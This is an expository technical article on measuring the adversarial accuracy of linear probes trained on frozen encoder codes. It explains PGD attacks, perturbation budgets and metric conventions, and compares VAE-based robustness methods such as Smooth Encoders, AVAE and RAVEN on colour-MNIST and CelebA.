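# Adversarial accuracy of linear probes on learned latent codes

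## What adversarial accuracy measures when a linear probe reads a latent code

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on the output of a neural network, without changing the network, to find out what the network has learned. If a classifier this simple can tell cats from dogs using only that output, the network must already have largely separated them. Adversarial accuracy is the share of test examples that the probe still classifies correctly when an attacker may alter each input, within a fixed limit, in whatever way is worst for the probe.

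The probe comes from research on representation learning, and the attacker from research on the security and reliability of image classifiers. Adversarial accuracy is a percentage of a test set, like ordinary accuracy, but it depends on the network, the probe, the limit on the attacker's changes, and how hard the attacker searched for a damaging one.

### From an input to a predicted class

Write $x$ for an input, for instance an image as a list of pixel values. The encoder $f$ is the trained network, and its output $z = f(x)$ is the latent code, a vector of numbers. The probe has one weight vector $w_k$ and one offset $b_k$ for each class $k$. It computes a score for every class,

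$$s_k(x) = w_k \cdot f(x) + b_k,$$

and predicts the class with the largest score. Between any two classes the boundary is therefore flat in the space of codes, however tangled it may look in the space of images. Small variations exist. *Benchmarking Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification* (2025), which applies probes to microscope images, leaves out the offset, so that all the boundaries pass through the origin.

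The encoder stays frozen while the researcher trains only the probe's $w_k$ and $b_k$. High accuracy must then come from class information that the code already held, which is why *Transformer Geometry Observatory TGO-III* (2026) reads probe accuracy as a property of the representation. If the encoder's weights changed too, the encoder could learn the task during the test, and the score would describe the retrained network. Some of the relevant evidence comes from encoders that were not frozen. In *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models*, Korshunova, Stutz and colleagues (2021) attacked classifiers that end in a linear layer on top of a compressed code, but they trained that layer together with the encoder. Their results are relevant to codes under attack but are not strictly probe results.

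Freezing the encoder fixes only its weights. Anyone who has the encoder can still compute how its output responds to a small change in its input, and the attacks depend on this.

Codes come from several kinds of encoder. A variational autoencoder (VAE) learns its code without any labels, using two networks. The encoder takes an image and outputs the mean and variance of a Gaussian distribution over codes. The decoder takes a code drawn from that distribution and tries to rebuild the image. Training maximises

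$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}[\log p(x|z)] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\big),$$

where $q(z|x)$ is the encoder's distribution and $p(x|z)$ the decoder's. The first term rewards good reconstruction, and the second, a measure of the difference between two distributions, penalises encoder outputs that stray far from a standard Gaussian. For probing, the researcher sets the decoder aside and takes the mean as the code. Cemgil, Ghaisas and colleagues (2020), in *The Autoencoding Variational Autoencoder*, do this with codes of 64 numbers. They also point out a weakness in the objective: it constrains the encoder only at the training images. Between and around those images the encoder is free to send two nearly identical pictures to distant codes.

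Using the mean also ensures that the same image always gets the same code. Korshunova and colleagues tested some of their models both with the mean and by averaging the predictions from 12 randomly drawn codes, and the two methods gave different accuracies under attack.

Self-supervised image encoders also do without labels. *When Softmax Fails at the Top* (2026) uses encoders trained with SimCLR, which teaches a network to give similar outputs to two randomly altered versions of one image and dissimilar outputs to different images. During training, a small extra network called the projection head is added on top of the encoder, and the probe reads the code from the layer before that head. The paper fits five probes to each encoder, each with a different random seed, and averages their accuracies, because the probe's starting weights and the order of the training batches slightly change the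 result even when the encoder is fixed.

A sparse autoencoder takes the vector of activations at one layer of a language model and rewrites it as a weighted sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary. The code is the list of coefficients, nearly all of them zero, and is usually much longer than the activation vector. To produce the code, an input passes through the language model up to that layer and then through the sparse autoencoder. The input is text, which is discrete, so it can't be changed by arbitrarily small amounts.

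### What the attacker may change

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered so that a classifier gets it wrong. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the usual formal definition, in which $x'$ is an adversarial example if the classifier errs on it and its distance from a natural input $x$ is at most $\varepsilon$, the perturbation budget. This definition assumes that no change within the budget alters what the picture shows, so the right answer for $x$ is also right for $x'$.

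Distance needs a norm, a rule for turning a list of pixel changes $\delta = x' - x$ into one size. Two norms dominate:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}.$$

L∞ distance is the largest change to any single pixel value, and L2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance. All the inputs within $\varepsilon$ of $x$ form a norm ball around it. Under L∞, the attacker may change every pixel value by up to $\varepsilon$ at once. Under L2, $\varepsilon$ limits the combined size of the changes, so the attacker may change many pixel values slightly or one pixel value by as much as $\varepsilon$.

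The same number means quite different budgets in L∞ and L2. CIFAR-10, a common test set of small photographs, has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 values per image. On a scale from 0 to 1, the usual L∞ budget for these images is 8/255, about 0.031. Changing every value by that much moves the image by 0.031 × √3072 ≈ 1.74 in L2. The usual L2 budget is 0.5, which is enough to change every value by about 2.3/255 or a single value by half its range. A reported budget also needs its pixel scale. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, write $\varepsilon = 8$ for pixels that run from 0 to 255, which is the same as 8/255 on the 0 to 1 scale. Cemgil and colleagues scale pixels from 0 to 1 and use budgets of 0.1 and 0.2, which are 25.5/255 and 51/255.

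Sensible attack budgets have an upper limit. Carlini and colleagues note that if pixels range from 0 to 1, an attacker with an L∞ budget of 0.5 can turn any image into the same flat grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing.

Random noise is easier to produce than an attack of the same size, but it is worse at finding rare failures. Carlini and colleagues describe a system that fails once in a billion tries. A test of a million random tries has just under a 0.1% chance of catching the failure, while an attacker searching for it may find it quickly.

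The attacker usually has white-box access, meaning complete knowledge of the model. For a probe, this includes the weights of both the encoder and the probe. Carlini and colleagues defend this setting with a principle from cryptography, that a system should not rely on keeping its design secret. A simpler argument for probes is that few of them protect anything an opponent would want to steal. A researcher who attacks a probe wants to find the worst case inside the ball, and withholding information from the search makes that harder.

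The attacker changes the input and reaches the code only through the encoder. (A latent-space attack, which changes $z$ directly, poses a different problem, since many points near $z$ may not be the code of any image near $x$.) The encoder maps the ball of inputs around $x$ to a set of codes, and the example withstands the attack if that whole set lies on the correct side of the probe's boundaries. It can fail because the encoder spreads a small ball of images into a large set of codes, or because the probe's boundary is closer to the code than it needs to be. Adversarial accuracy counts both failures in the same way, which causes much of the disagreement over how to read the metric.

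### Projected gradient descent, step by step

To find the most damaging point in the ball, an attack searches for the $\delta$ within the budget that maximises the classifier's loss on the true class $y$. The loss is commonly the cross-entropy $L = -\log p_y$, where $p_k$ is the probability that the classifier assigns to class $k$ after applying softmax to the scores $s_k$. The standard search method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) established as the common benchmark. For an L∞ budget, PGD runs as follows.

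1. Pick a random starting point $x^0$ in the ball around $x$.
2. Pass the current point through the encoder and the probe and compute the loss for the true class.
3. Compute the gradient of that loss with respect to the input, working back through the probe and then through the encoder.
4. Move every pixel value by a fixed step $\alpha$ in whichever direction raises the loss.
5. Project: bring any value that has moved more than $\varepsilon$ from its original back to the edge of the permitted interval, and any value outside the valid pixel range back into it.
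6. Return to step 2 until the chosen number of steps is up, then start again from a new random point if the computing budget allows.

In one line, with $\Pi$ for the projection, each round is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^t, y))\big).$$

With a budget of 0.10, a pixel with value 0.50 can range from 0.40 to 0.60. If the random start puts it at 0.47 and brightening it raises the loss, steps of 0.04 move it to 0.51, 0.55 and 0.59. The next step takes it to 0.63, and the projection brings it back to 0.60. It stays there unless the other pixels, which move at the same time, change enough that darkening this one raises the loss. If the probe predicts a class other than $y$ at any point, the attack has succeeded on this image.

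For a probe on a frozen encoder one can write the gradient in step 3 out in full. Let $J_f(x)$ be the matrix of partial derivatives of the code with respect to the input. Then

$$\nabla_x L = J_f(x)^{\top} \sum_k \big(p_k - \mathbf{1}[k=y]\big)\, w_k .$$

The sum is a direction in the space of codes that depends only on the probe's weights and the current probabilities. It points away from the weight vector of the true class and towards those of the other classes; with two classes it is a positive multiple of $w_j - w_y$. The matrix $J_f(x)^{\top}$ converts this direction into pixel changes. If the encoder's code barely responds along that direction, the gradient gives the attacker little help. The gradient can be just as unhelpful when the derivatives are useless at $x$ but damaging inputs lie a short distance away. This is called gradient obfuscation, and an attacker cannot distinguish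 the two cases from the gradient alone.

For an L2 budget, each step follows the gradient, scaled to a fixed length, and the projection moves the point straight back towards $x$. A single signed-gradient step of size $\varepsilon$ from the original image, with no random start, is the fast gradient sign method, an older and weaker attack. Uesato and colleagues replace the cross-entropy with the margin $s_y - \max_{j \neq y} s_j$, the true class's score minus the highest score among the other classes, and try to push it below zero. They use the margin because they find it easier to optimise.

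The number of attack steps varies widely between papers. In one of their tests, Korshunova and colleagues ran 40 steps of size 0.01 with a budget of 0.2, just enough to move a pixel from one end of its permitted interval to the other. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) reports PGD with 1,000 steps against linear heads on four kinds of encoder, one trained with labels and three without.

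### The definition, and why a measured score errs upwards

Let $h(x)$ be the class that the probe predicts for $x$. The true adversarial accuracy at budget $\varepsilon$, on a test set of $N$ examples, is

$$A(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\,h(x_i+\delta) = y_i \ \text{ for every } \delta \text{ with } \|\delta\| \le \varepsilon\,\big].$$

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of image classifiers under attack, calls this quantity robust accuracy. At $\varepsilon = 0$ it is the clean accuracy. An example that the probe gets wrong without any change counts as wrong at every budget, because "no change" is always permitted. $A(\varepsilon)$ never rises as the budget grows, because a larger ball contains every smaller one around the same point.

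This definition is hard to apply to a deep encoder because it covers every allowed perturbation. If the encoder were linear, $f(x) = Mx$ for some matrix $M$, an L∞ attacker could reduce the lead of class $y$ over class $j$ by at most $\varepsilon\,\|M^{\top}(w_y - w_j)\|_1$, where $\|\cdot\|_1$ adds up the absolute values. One could then check each example by arithmetic, ignoring the limits of the pixel range. For neural networks, Croce and colleagues note that the exact calculation is NP-hard even with a single layer, which in practice means that no known method scales to large networks.

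So researchers run an attack instead. The attack tries some points in the ball and stops. If it finds an input that the probe misclassifies, the matter is settled and the example is not robust. If it finds none, either there is none or the search missed it, and the measured score counts the example as a survivor in both cases. Every truly robust example survives, and some fragile ones may survive too. With $\hat{A}_a(\varepsilon)$ for the accuracy measured under attack $a$,

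$$A(\varepsilon) \le \hat{A}_a(\varepsilon).$$

Ordinary test accuracy has random error, which shrinks as the test set grows. The error from an imperfect search for adversarial examples is always in the same direction, and only a better search can reduce it, however many test images are used.

For the same reason, it is better to combine attacks example by example. Suppose a probe classifies 940 of 1,000 images correctly. One attack breaks 250 of those and another breaks 200, with 150 in common. Separately, the attacks give adversarial accuracies of 69.0% and 74.0%. Together they break 300 different images, so the best available estimate is 64.0%. AutoAttack, the fixed ensemble that RobustBench uses, combines its attacks this way.

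The gap between true and measured risk varies between networks. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual images, on networks for handwritten digits and for CIFAR-10. The losses it reached were very close together, with no extreme outliers. They took this as a sign that no gradient-based method would do much better, though they granted that isolated worse points might exist. Their finding did not carry over to many other networks. Uesato and colleagues re-attacked PixelDefend, a defence for image classifiers that had kept 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under its original evaluation at 8/255. With a stronger search, they brought its accuracy below 10%. They call the difference between true and measured risk a model's obscurity to the attack.

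Certified accuracy is a lower bound on $A(\varepsilon)$. It is the share of examples that the probe classifies correctly and for which there is a proof that no perturbation in the ball changes the prediction. Croce and colleagues leave certified accuracy out of their ranking because it is often far below $A(\varepsilon)$ unless the training procedure was designed with certification in mind.

The inequality holds only if the attack stays inside the ball and the prediction for a given input is fixed. A bug in the projection step is enough to violate the first condition. A probe that reads a randomly drawn VAE code can violate the second, because it may be right about an image on one draw and wrong on the next. "Classified correctly at every point" then has no single meaning, which is part of the reason Croce and colleagues exclude randomised classifiers from their ranking. Using the encoder's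 mean as the code avoids this problem.

### Three ways of counting

*RoBIC* (2021) repeats a common complaint that no two papers report the same statistics for the same attack on the same model and images. Part of the confusion comes from how results are counted. Of the 1,000 images in the earlier example, the probe classifies 940 correctly and 60 wrongly. The attack turns 300 of the 940 into errors and changes the predicted class of 40 of the 60 that were already wrong.

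| Quantity | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 940 / 1,000 | 94.0% |
| Adversarial accuracy | (940 − 300) / 1,000 | 64.0% |
| Attack success rate | 300 / 940 | 31.9% |
| Share of predictions left unchanged | (1,000 − 300 − 40) / 1,000 | 66.0% |

Adversarial accuracy is a share of all 1,000 examples, and it does not depend on what the attack does to the 60 that the probe had already misclassified. The attack success rate is the share of the other 940 that the attack makes the probe misclassify. Given the clean accuracy, either rate can be calculated from the other: 0.94 × (1 − 0.319) = 0.64. The share of unchanged predictions ignores the true labels, and the other figures only narrow it to between 64.0%, if the attack changed the predictions for all 60, and 70.0%, if it changed none of them.

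The names of these metrics don't reliably indicate what they measure. In *TextDecepter* (2020), an attack on text classifiers, "attack success rate" means the original accuracy minus the accuracy after the attack. By that definition, the rate here would be 30.0 points instead of the 31.9% in the table. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) reports a "fooling ratio", the proportion of images whose predicted label changes, which here would be 34.0%, or 100% minus the unchanged share. Carlini and colleagues note in a footnote that papers differ on whether the original input must be classified correctly before its altered version can count as an adversarial example.

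When probes are used to compare encoders, these differences can reverse the ranking, because encoders often differ in clean accuracy. Suppose a probe on a second encoder classifies only 700 of the 1,000 images correctly, and the attack makes it misclassify 100 of those. Its adversarial accuracy is 60.0%, below the first encoder's 64.0%, but its attack success rate is also lower, at 14.3% compared with 31.9%, so the two measures favor different encoders. The share of unchanged predictions can be even more misleading. An encoder that maps every image to the same code leaves 100% of predictions unchanged under any attack, but its adversarial accuracy on ten equally common classes is 10%.

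Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, distinguish definitions by what the prediction on the altered input must differ from for an attack to succeed: the prediction on the original input, the true label of the original input, or the true label of the altered input. The unchanged share follows from the first comparison and adversarial accuracy from the second. The third is arguably what one wants, since a perturbation that turns a 3 into an 8 ought to change the answer. But it needs labels for the altered inputs, which are usually unavailable, as *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) notes. If the budget is small enough that true labels never change within the ball, the second and third comparisons agree. The first agrees with them only if the classifier was also right about every original input. A probe with 94% clean accuracy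 does not meet that condition, and a probe on a weak encoder may misclassify many more of the original inputs.

Software commonly computes adversarial accuracy by attacking every image and recomputing accuracy on the results, which can overstate it. If 10 of the 40 misclassified images whose predictions changed were now assigned to their true class, this procedure would give 65.0%. Under the definition, those 10 still count as errors because the probe misclassified them before the attack. The figure of 40 also depends on the attack. An attack that raises the loss on the true class pushes a misclassified image further from that class, which need not change the prediction. An attack aimed at the current prediction would probably change more predictions.

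When a paper's wording leaves the convention unclear, its value at a budget of zero usually shows which one it uses. Cemgil and colleagues define adversarial accuracy as the percentage of examples for which the attack finds no adversarial example, and describe the attack's goal as changing the decision to a different class. This could mean the share of predictions that stay unchanged. But for a probe that reads digits from the codes of an ordinary VAE, they report 93.8% at $\varepsilon = 0$. With no attack, no prediction changes, so the unchanged share would be 100%, whether measured over all examples or only the correctly classified ones. The 93.8% can only be the clean accuracy, so their figures at larger budgets are adversarial accuracies in the sense defined here, which includes the probe's original mistakes as errors.

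## The case for one score at a fixed budget

People who train encoders for others often don't know how the codes will be used. One user may want to read digits from them and another colours, and neither may have the labels or computing time to build a robust classifier. An obvious test is therefore to fit an ordinary linear classifier to the codes, attack it within a fixed budget, and report the percentage of test examples it still classifies correctly. A high percentage suggests that the robustness comes from the codes, since the classifier wasn't trained to be robust.

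In *Adversarially Robust Representations with Smooth Encoders*, Cemgil, Ghaisas and colleagues (2020) seek a representation that serves several tasks, including tasks unknown when training begins. They say they are not trying to build the strongest robust classifier for any one task. Developers usually make a classifier robust through adversarial training, which uses labelled, attacked examples and must be repeated for every new task. A robust encoder would need the compute-intensive training only once. The team also found that probes fitted with a small fraction of the labels withstood attack about as well as probes fitted with all of them, which makes sense if most of the robustness comes from the encoder.

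Someone choosing between two encoders mostly needs to know which one will be more robust with the kind of classifier that people actually build. For this purpose, it is not a serious flaw that adversarial accuracy combines the encoder's failures with the probe's, because users will encounter both.

### From spoiled reconstructions to misled probes

Earlier work on attacking VAEs looked at images instead. *Alleviating Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders with MCMC* (Kuzina, Welling and Tomczak, 2022) lists the main types of attack. In some, the attacker looks for the small change to the input that most alters the decoder's output. In others, the attacker picks a target image and looks for a change that makes the VAE encode or reconstruct the input as though it were the target. One way to score the damage is to compare the reconstructions before and after the attack using multi-scale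 structural similarity, which compares two images at several resolutions and equals 1 when they are identical.

Measuring damage to the reconstruction is sensible if the VAE's job is to compress or generate images, but it is less informative about the code. In the Smooth Encoders paper, Cemgil and colleagues point out that a reconstruction can be spoiled either because the encoder mapped the altered image to a distant code or because the decoder turned two nearby codes into very different pictures. Using a probe removes the decoder from the test, but it also limits the test to one property of the image. For example, an attack can change a face's hair colour in the reconstruction without affecting a probe that detects glasses.

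An encoder can do much better than another on reconstruction similarity under attack and hardly better on probe accuracy. Kuzina and colleagues tested both measures on colour-MNIST, a set of handwritten digits each tinted one of seven colours. They compared an ordinary VAE with a β-VAE, which gives extra weight to the KL term in the VAE objective, and for each measure they reported the weight that did best. At an L∞ budget of 0.1, the β-VAE's reconstructions kept a similarity of 0.75 after an attack on the encoder, compared with 0.36 for the ordinary VAE. But when the attacker targeted a digit probe, both encoders were nearly useless, with accuracy of 8% for the β-VAE and 4% for the ordinary VAE, a difference no larger than the reported error.

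### What the VAE objective leaves open

A small model in the Smooth Encoders paper shows why the VAE objective constrains the encoder only at the training images. Suppose there are finitely many possible inputs $i$ and codes $j$, and input $i$ appears $s_i$ times in the training set. Maximising the VAE objective over the whole set then amounts to minimising

$$\sum_{i,j} s_i\, q(j|i)\,\log\frac{s_i\, q(j|i)}{p(i|j)\,p(j)},$$

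where $q$ is the encoder and $p(i|j)$ the decoder. If an input never appears, $s_i = 0$ and all its terms vanish. The encoder may then map that input anywhere at no cost. In the small model, which stores a separate mean and spread for every input, these settings simply stayed at their random starting values.

The decoder came out smooth even though the objective doesn't require smoothness there either. Cemgil and colleagues attribute this to the encoder's randomness. The encoder maps each training image to a cloud of codes, and the decoder has to produce roughly the same picture from all of them, so neighbouring codes decode to similar pictures. The encoder gets no comparable smoothing, because training never includes a set of slightly different images that should share a code. Good samples from a VAE's decoder are therefore poor evidence that its encoder is robust.

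It is less clear how far this argument applies to real networks. A neural encoder uses the same weights for every input, so training on some images affects how it encodes others, and the paper describes its model as imitating a network of very high capacity. The argument establishes that the objective permits a fragile encoder, but experiments are needed to determine whether a trained VAE has one.

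Better optimisation would not close the gap. In the follow-up on the Autoencoding VAE (AVAE), Cemgil and colleagues note that even achieving the best possible value of the objective on a finite dataset does not constrain the encoder away from that data. They also show that colour-MNIST images drift when an ordinary VAE repeatedly encodes and decodes them. If the encoder and decoder were linear and matched each other, as in principal component analysis, then without noise the first round would project the image onto a fixed subspace and later rounds would leave it unchanged. The drift shows that the VAE's encoder does not map decoded images back to the codes that produced them.

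### Smooth Encoders: training on attacked images

The obvious remedy is to train the encoder on nearby images, especially those it handles worst. For each training image $x$, Smooth Encoder training runs PGD within a chosen radius to find an image $x'$ whose code distribution is as far as possible from that of $x$. The distance is a Wasserstein distance, which roughly measures how much mass must move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. For two Gaussians with the same variance, it depends only on the distance between their means. An extra term in the objective then pulls the two codes together.

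This needs no labels, since the attack is designed to move the code rather than to reach a particular class. The altered image also has no effect on the decoder's gradient. The decoder is supposed to model the real data, and training it on altered images would change what it models.

Why should this help a probe that nobody has trained yet? Suppose that no change within the budget can move the code by more than a distance $E$. For any probe, and any class $j$ other than the true class $y$, the lead of $y$ then satisfies

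$$s_y(x') - s_j(x') \;\ge\; s_y(x) - s_j(x) - E\,\|w_y - w_j\|_2 .$$

The prediction is safe if the original lead over each other class is larger than $E\,\|w_y - w_j\|_2$. The quantity $E$ belongs to the encoder alone, so making it smaller can help a digit probe and a colour probe at once. But $E$ would make a poor score by itself. Dividing every code by ten also divides $E$ by ten, and a probe with weights ten times larger would make exactly the same mistakes as before. Adversarial accuracy ignores that kind of rescaling, which is a good reason to prefer it. (The training attack only approximates the worst case, so it doesn't guarantee any particular $E$.)

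The search for bad cases mattered. When Cemgil and colleagues replaced the attacked images with random points from the same ball, robustness improved only a little over an ordinary VAE. On colour-MNIST they trained with 20 attack steps and no restarts, and they found stronger attacks impractical.

They then applied the idea to CelebA, a collection of photographs of celebrities' faces, with 17 yes-or-no attributes as tasks. At a budget of 0.1, the probes on an ordinary VAE scored 0.0% on all 17, while those on one Smooth Encoder scored from 86.5% for baldness down to 0.6% for lipstick. This makes it hard to sum up an encoder in a single number, because even with the budget and the attack fixed, the same encoder has a separate score for every task.

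The attack on an ordinary VAE's moustache probe added a pattern with no visible structure to the face. To fool the same kind of probe on a Smooth Encoder, the attack more or less drew a beard. The authors take this as a sign that the encoder has learned more meaningful features, though they examined such examples only informally. The result also raises some doubt about the definition of the score, which assumes that no change within the budget alters the right answer. If a budget of 0.1 is enough to draw a recognisable beard, the classifier may not have made a mistake.

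### AVAE: training on the decoder's own pictures

Running an attack for every training image is slow, and the developer has to choose a radius in advance. AVAE avoids both problems by getting its extra images from the decoder.

1. Encode a training image $x$ and draw a code $z$ from the resulting distribution.
2. Decode $z$ into a new image $\tilde{x}$, and treat that image as fixed data, so that no gradient passes back through the decoder.
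3. Encode $\tilde{x}$ to get a distribution for a second code, $z'$.
4. Update the networks to do the usual VAE job on $x$ and to bring $z'$ close to $z$.

The objective is the ordinary VAE objective for $x$ plus two terms,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log p_\rho(z'|z)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log q(z'|\tilde{x})\big], \qquad p_\rho(z'|z) = \mathcal{N}\big(\rho z,\ (1-\rho^2) I\big).$$

The term with $p_\rho$ rewards a second code that lands near the original one, and the other term keeps the encoder's distribution from shrinking to a point. The coupling strength $\rho$ sets how close the two codes should be. In the main experiment it is 0.975, so $z'$ should fall around $0.975z$ with a standard deviation of about 0.22 in each coordinate. On colour-MNIST, adversarial accuracy was high when $\rho$ was close to 1.

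In an idealised case, where the decoder adds no noise and never produces the same image from two different codes, the ideal encoder recovers $z$ exactly. This does not guarantee robustness, because training covers images that the decoder can produce, and an adversarially perturbed image may not be one of them. Cemgil and colleagues suggest that an encoder that treats the decoder's images consistently will also be smooth around real images, but they offer no formal guarantee, so their case depends on the measured scores.

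### The protocol and the colour-MNIST result

The evaluation has three steps, and later studies refer back to them.

1. Train the encoder and decoder without reference to any classification task.
2. Freeze the encoder, take the mean of its 64-dimensional code distribution as the code, and fit a linear classifier to the codes of unaltered images in the normal way.
3. Attack every test image with PGD, through the encoder and the classifier together, and report the adversarial accuracy.

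For colour-MNIST, the AVAE paper uses an L∞ PGD attack with 40 steps and 10 random restarts. The earlier paper on Smooth Encoders used 100 steps and 10 restarts, and reports that weaker attacks, such as 50 steps without restarts, typically gave much higher accuracies. The following results from the AVAE paper are percentages for convolutional networks. With no attack, every probe identified the colours perfectly.

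| Encoder | Digits, no attack | Digits, ε = 0.1 | Colours, ε = 0.1 | Training time relative to a VAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary VAE | 93.8 | 5.8 | 19.9 | 1 |
| Smooth Encoder, trained at radius 0.1 | 94.3 | 89.6 | 100.0 | 4 |
| AVAE | 97.3 | 88.1 | 99.8 | 1.5 |
| Both methods together, radius 0.1 | 97.4 | 93.6 | 100.0 | 4.7 |
| Ordinary VAE, then trained further on its own samples | 94.1 | 72.8 | 99.6 | 1.5 |

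This is the best evidence for the single-score view. Probes on codes from the ordinary VAE and the Smooth Encoder differ by half a point in clean accuracy but by almost 84 points under attack. All the probes had the same ordinary training, so a difference that large most likely comes from the encoder. A user who expected altered inputs would want to know about it, and couldn't learn it from clean accuracy.

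The last row of the table comes from a variant that starts with a trained VAE, freezes its decoder, and retrains the encoder on images that the decoder generates. It doesn't need the original training data. Its score of 72.8% is well below those of the other methods, but it suggests that much of the VAE's fragility can be repaired after training.

The choice between the Smooth Encoder and AVAE is less clear. The Smooth Encoder is 1.5 points more accurate under attack, but AVAE is 3 points more accurate on clean data, so the attack does more damage to AVAE. About 9.5% of the digits that the AVAE probe had classified correctly are misclassified under attack, compared with about 5.0% for the Smooth Encoder. However, the Smooth Encoder was trained against PGD in the same norm and at the same radius as the test, while AVAE was trained without any attacks. Cemgil and colleagues were surprised that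 AVAE came so close. At a budget of 0.2, this Smooth Encoder falls far behind AVAE. Cemgil and colleagues also report that AVAE is robust on CelebA, though unevenly across tasks.

Neither method adds anything at test time, so PGD computes gradients through the same network that makes the predictions. In that sense the attack accounts for the defence, but nobody tailored it further to either method. Whether 40 steps are enough has become a pressing question for information-bottleneck models too.

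AVAE's encoder is robust, but its decoder produces slightly worse images than the VAE's. Its Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures how far generated images differ statistically from real ones, is 15.46, compared with 12.44 for the VAE (lower is better). These figures may not be reliable. Kuzina and colleagues measured a distance of 2.1 for their own colour-MNIST VAE, along with a much lower reconstruction error. They suspect a mistake in both of the earlier papers and raised this with the original authors. Their concern is about image quality, not the probe scores, but it leaves some doubt about how similar the two groups' models are.

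### What later studies kept and what they changed

Kuzina and colleagues kept the linear classifier on mean codes but put the defence somewhere else. They leave the VAE's training alone and correct the code when an image arrives. Their idea is that an attack pushes the code to a place that the decoder would consider unlikely for that image. So they start from the encoder's code and run Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling method that uses gradients to move towards more probable regions, with the target distribution

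$$p(z|x') \propto p(x'|z)\,p(z).$$

Codes from which the decoder could plausibly have drawn the attacked image get more weight. The corrected code then goes to the probe.

They support this with a bound on how far the corrected code's distribution can be from the encoder's distribution for the clean image. The bound shrinks as the sampler runs longer and as the encoder better approximates the true distribution. It also contains a term that depends on the size of the attack and is negligible only for very small perturbations. A budget of 0.1 per pixel allows an L2 change of up to 2.8 on a 28 × 28 image, so the bound offers little assurance at the budgets they test.

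In practice the sampling helped under attack and hurt without it. These are their results for a probe under an L∞ PGD attack at a budget of 0.1, in percent:

| Task | VAE, no attack | With sampling, no attack | VAE, ε = 0.1 | With sampling, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 90 | 76 | 8 | 25 |
| Fashion-MNIST clothing | 78 | 56 | 0 | 14 |
| Colour-MNIST digits | 100 | 42 | 4 | 16 |
| Colour-MNIST colours | 100 | 100 | 6 | 68 |

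The authors' claim that the method does not reduce performance on unattacked inputs holds for reconstruction error, which improved, but not for three of the four probes, which lost 14 points or more. For colour-MNIST digits, the probe lost 58 points on clean images and gained 12 on attacked ones, so a user would come out ahead only if more than about 83% of the inputs were under attack. Someone who saw only the score at 0.1 would conclude that the sampling had made the representation four times better.

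It is somewhat unclear what these percentages measure. Kuzina and colleagues define adversarial accuracy as the share of points whose predicted class stays the same, yet they report 90% for a VAE on MNIST with no attack. The no-attack column looks like clean accuracy, although drawing codes at random could also bring the figure below 100%. Most of the error margins for the plain VAEs are 3 to 6 points, about what one would expect from 50 test images, the number they used when attacking the encoder directly.

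The larger problem is that the attacker in the main experiments computes the altered image from the encoder and the probe alone, before the sampling is applied. An attack on the defended system would have to find an image that still causes an error after the sampler has moved the code. Kuzina and colleagues did try an attack that includes the sampling and found it much harder to carry out, but they report only how similar the reconstructions were. They consider it reasonable to assume that the attacker ignores the sampling, because an attacker might not have the decoder. That could be true for a deployed product, but the 25% on MNIST is still only an upper bound on worst-case accuracy within the budget, and little effort has gone into lowering it.

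Irobe, Aoki and colleagues (2024), in *Robust VAEs via Generating Process of Noise Augmented Data*, returned to changing the training. They first trained a VAE on MNIST images together with copies that had Gaussian noise added, with a standard deviation of 0.05. Adversarial accuracy barely changed, and the mean squared distance between the codes of a test image and its noisy copy rose from 0.89 to 3.24. Training an ordinary VAE to reconstruct both versions evidently doesn't push it to give them the same code, and the VAE may use the code to record the noise.

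Irobe and colleagues' method, RAVEN, treats the two codes as scattered closely around a common point, which adds a penalty on the distance between them. With the setting they chose for MNIST, the penalty is about 2,500 times the squared distance between the two mean codes. The average squared distance dropped to 0.53. RAVEN's clean accuracy on MNIST was 92.5%, about a percentage point above both the ordinary VAE and a Smooth Encoder. On Fashion-MNIST, the three were within a point of each other. Irobe and colleagues report that RAVEN did better than the Smooth Encoder under attack on both datasets, but they give these results as curves over a range of budgets, without a table of values.

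This is a little surprising, because random perturbations helped much less than adversarial ones in the original work on Smooth Encoders. The studies differ in several ways that could explain it, though no experiment has isolated the effect of each difference. RAVEN's decoder also learns from the noisy images, and its codes have only 10 numbers, while the earlier study used at least 32. Its networks are fully connected, while the earlier test of random points used convolutional ones.

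The attack also differs. Irobe and colleagues use L∞ PGD with 50 steps, each one twenty-fifth of the budget, to maximise the change in the encoder's output, measured by Wasserstein distance or KL divergence. Gradients pass through the trained RAVEN encoder, so the attack accounts for that part of the defence, but it never uses the probe or the label. It may therefore move the code a long way parallel to the probe's boundary without changing the prediction, when a shorter move across the boundary would have changed it. An encoder whose codes can move far without changing the prediction could score well on this test and still fail against an attacker who knew where the boundary was.

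## The case that the score is only as good as the attack

The AVAE paper reports 5.8% adversarial accuracy for a digit probe on an ordinary VAE. This is solid evidence that the probe is vulnerable, since a better attack could only lower the score. The 88.1% for the probe on AVAE is less certain evidence of robustness, because it shows only that one version of PGD usually failed to find a misclassified input near the original image.

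Carlini and colleagues call robustness a negative goal because establishing it requires showing that no attack works. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner describe the resulting imbalance between attackers, who need only one successful attack to refute a claim of robustness, and defenders, who must rule out every attack. On this view, a high adversarial accuracy deserves little trust until someone who knows how the model works has tried hard to lower it.

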